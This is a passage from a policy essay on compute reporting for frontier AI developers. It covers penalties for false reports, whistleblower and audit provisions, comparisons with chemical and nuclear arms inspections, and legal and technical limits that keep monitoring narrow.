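The EU's fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover also apply to providers that give the Commission incorrect or misleading information. A developer with yearly revenue of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

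If a developer that cares only about money would gain $100 million from a hidden training run and has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, a fine must exceed $500 million to deter it. The European maximum could be high enough, but the American ones are far too low unless the state can count many separate violations. Personal liability may matter more, because an executive who knowingly signs a materially false report to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. A regulator should also let developers correct honest mistakes without a penalty, or developers will have a reason to hide them.

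Employees may be the only people who know that a building is missing from the report. SB 53 protects employees who report a danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. A technician who noticed 100 unlisted chips would probably fall outside this group and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A compute reporting law should therefore protect data-centre staff, contractors and employees of cloud providers. It should also let them show the regulator trade secrets in confidence, because they might otherwise break the law by proving their case.

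From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If these audits covered compute, an auditor could compare the developer's reports with its chip purchases, electricity bills and job logs. The rules would need to specify who picks the auditor and who can redact its findings. If the developer controlled both, the audit would have the same weakness as a voluntary review. The regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and charge the developer for the work.

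### What chemical and nuclear inspectors may see

Arms inspectors have worked with industrial and military secrets for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on confidentiality, and agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, contain similar rules. Several of them would suit compute reports:

| Existing rule | Equivalent for compute reports |
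|---|---|
| During a challenge inspection, a state can limit chemical tests to whether listed substances are present | The computer that re-runs the work releases only "passed" or "failed" |
| A state can cover sensitive equipment, but must try to show in another way that it is complying | The developer can hide its architecture if it offers a proof or a re-run instead |
| IAEA staff can study especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises and leave them there | The auditor opens commitments in the developer's building and takes no copies |
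| Chemical inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave | Auditors accept similar duties before they see a job log |

These rules don't always overcome distrust. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. A state might have the same worry about inspectors who learn where its AI chips are.

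Biological weapons may be the closer comparison. States never agreed on a formal system for checking compliance with the treaty that bans them. One main reason is that the same research can serve defence or attack, so inspectors would have to examine civilian biotechnology companies and might learn their trade secrets. AI has the same difficulty, since a state could use one model for both customer service and military planning.

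AI inspections also differ from nuclear ones because model weights are easy to copy. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. An inspector who stole that much would leave the stock short, but copying a model's weights removes nothing. A leak during an AI inspection could therefore spread what the agreement was meant to control. Nuclear and chemical work can also leave traces that inspectors find years later. Calculations leave no lasting trace on a chip, so AI inspectors depend on records made at the time.

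A sealed machine can do much of the checking of a compute report, so fewer people need to see any secrets than in a nuclear inspection, where the inspector usually has to enter the plant.

### Keeping the monitoring narrow

Opponents of compute monitoring fear that a government will start by asking for compute totals and later demand customers' conversations. The fear is reasonable because building the system costs more than extending it. Once approved software runs on every server and sends regular reports, an update could make it record prompts too. Some of the stronger designs already require records of conversations, which would also be useful to the police.

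The American draft rule of 2024 shows that a scheme can be broad from the start. Its AI provisions covered foreign customers who trained large models, but another part would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The rule also would have let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models might be useful for malicious purposes, so the government could have widened the AI provisions without a new law.

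Heim and colleagues would limit oversight to the few companies able to build or run the most advanced models. They point out that privacy laws such as the EU's protect people more than companies, so reports on corporate training runs are less of a problem. This argument is weaker for inference, where the data comes from millions of people. *Compute Monitoring* recommends limiting what information governments may request and which companies must provide it. It also favours chips that measure only what is needed to check compliance.

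The law could list every field in the report and forbid other agencies from using the information for unrelated purposes. It could set a date for deleting supporting records and expire after a few years unless the legislature renewed it. The regulator could publish how many requests it received from police and intelligence agencies. A future legislature could repeal these limits, but it would have to do so openly.

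Technical controls could make it harder to change the reporting software quietly. The Oxford report describes dividing the power to license chips among several parties so that none can issue a licence alone. Chips could likewise accept an update to the reporting software only if the regulator, the developer and an independent body had all signed it. Any one of them could then block an update, including an urgent security fix. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that risk, but it would let the regulator and the independent body add a new kind of monitoring against the developer's wishes.
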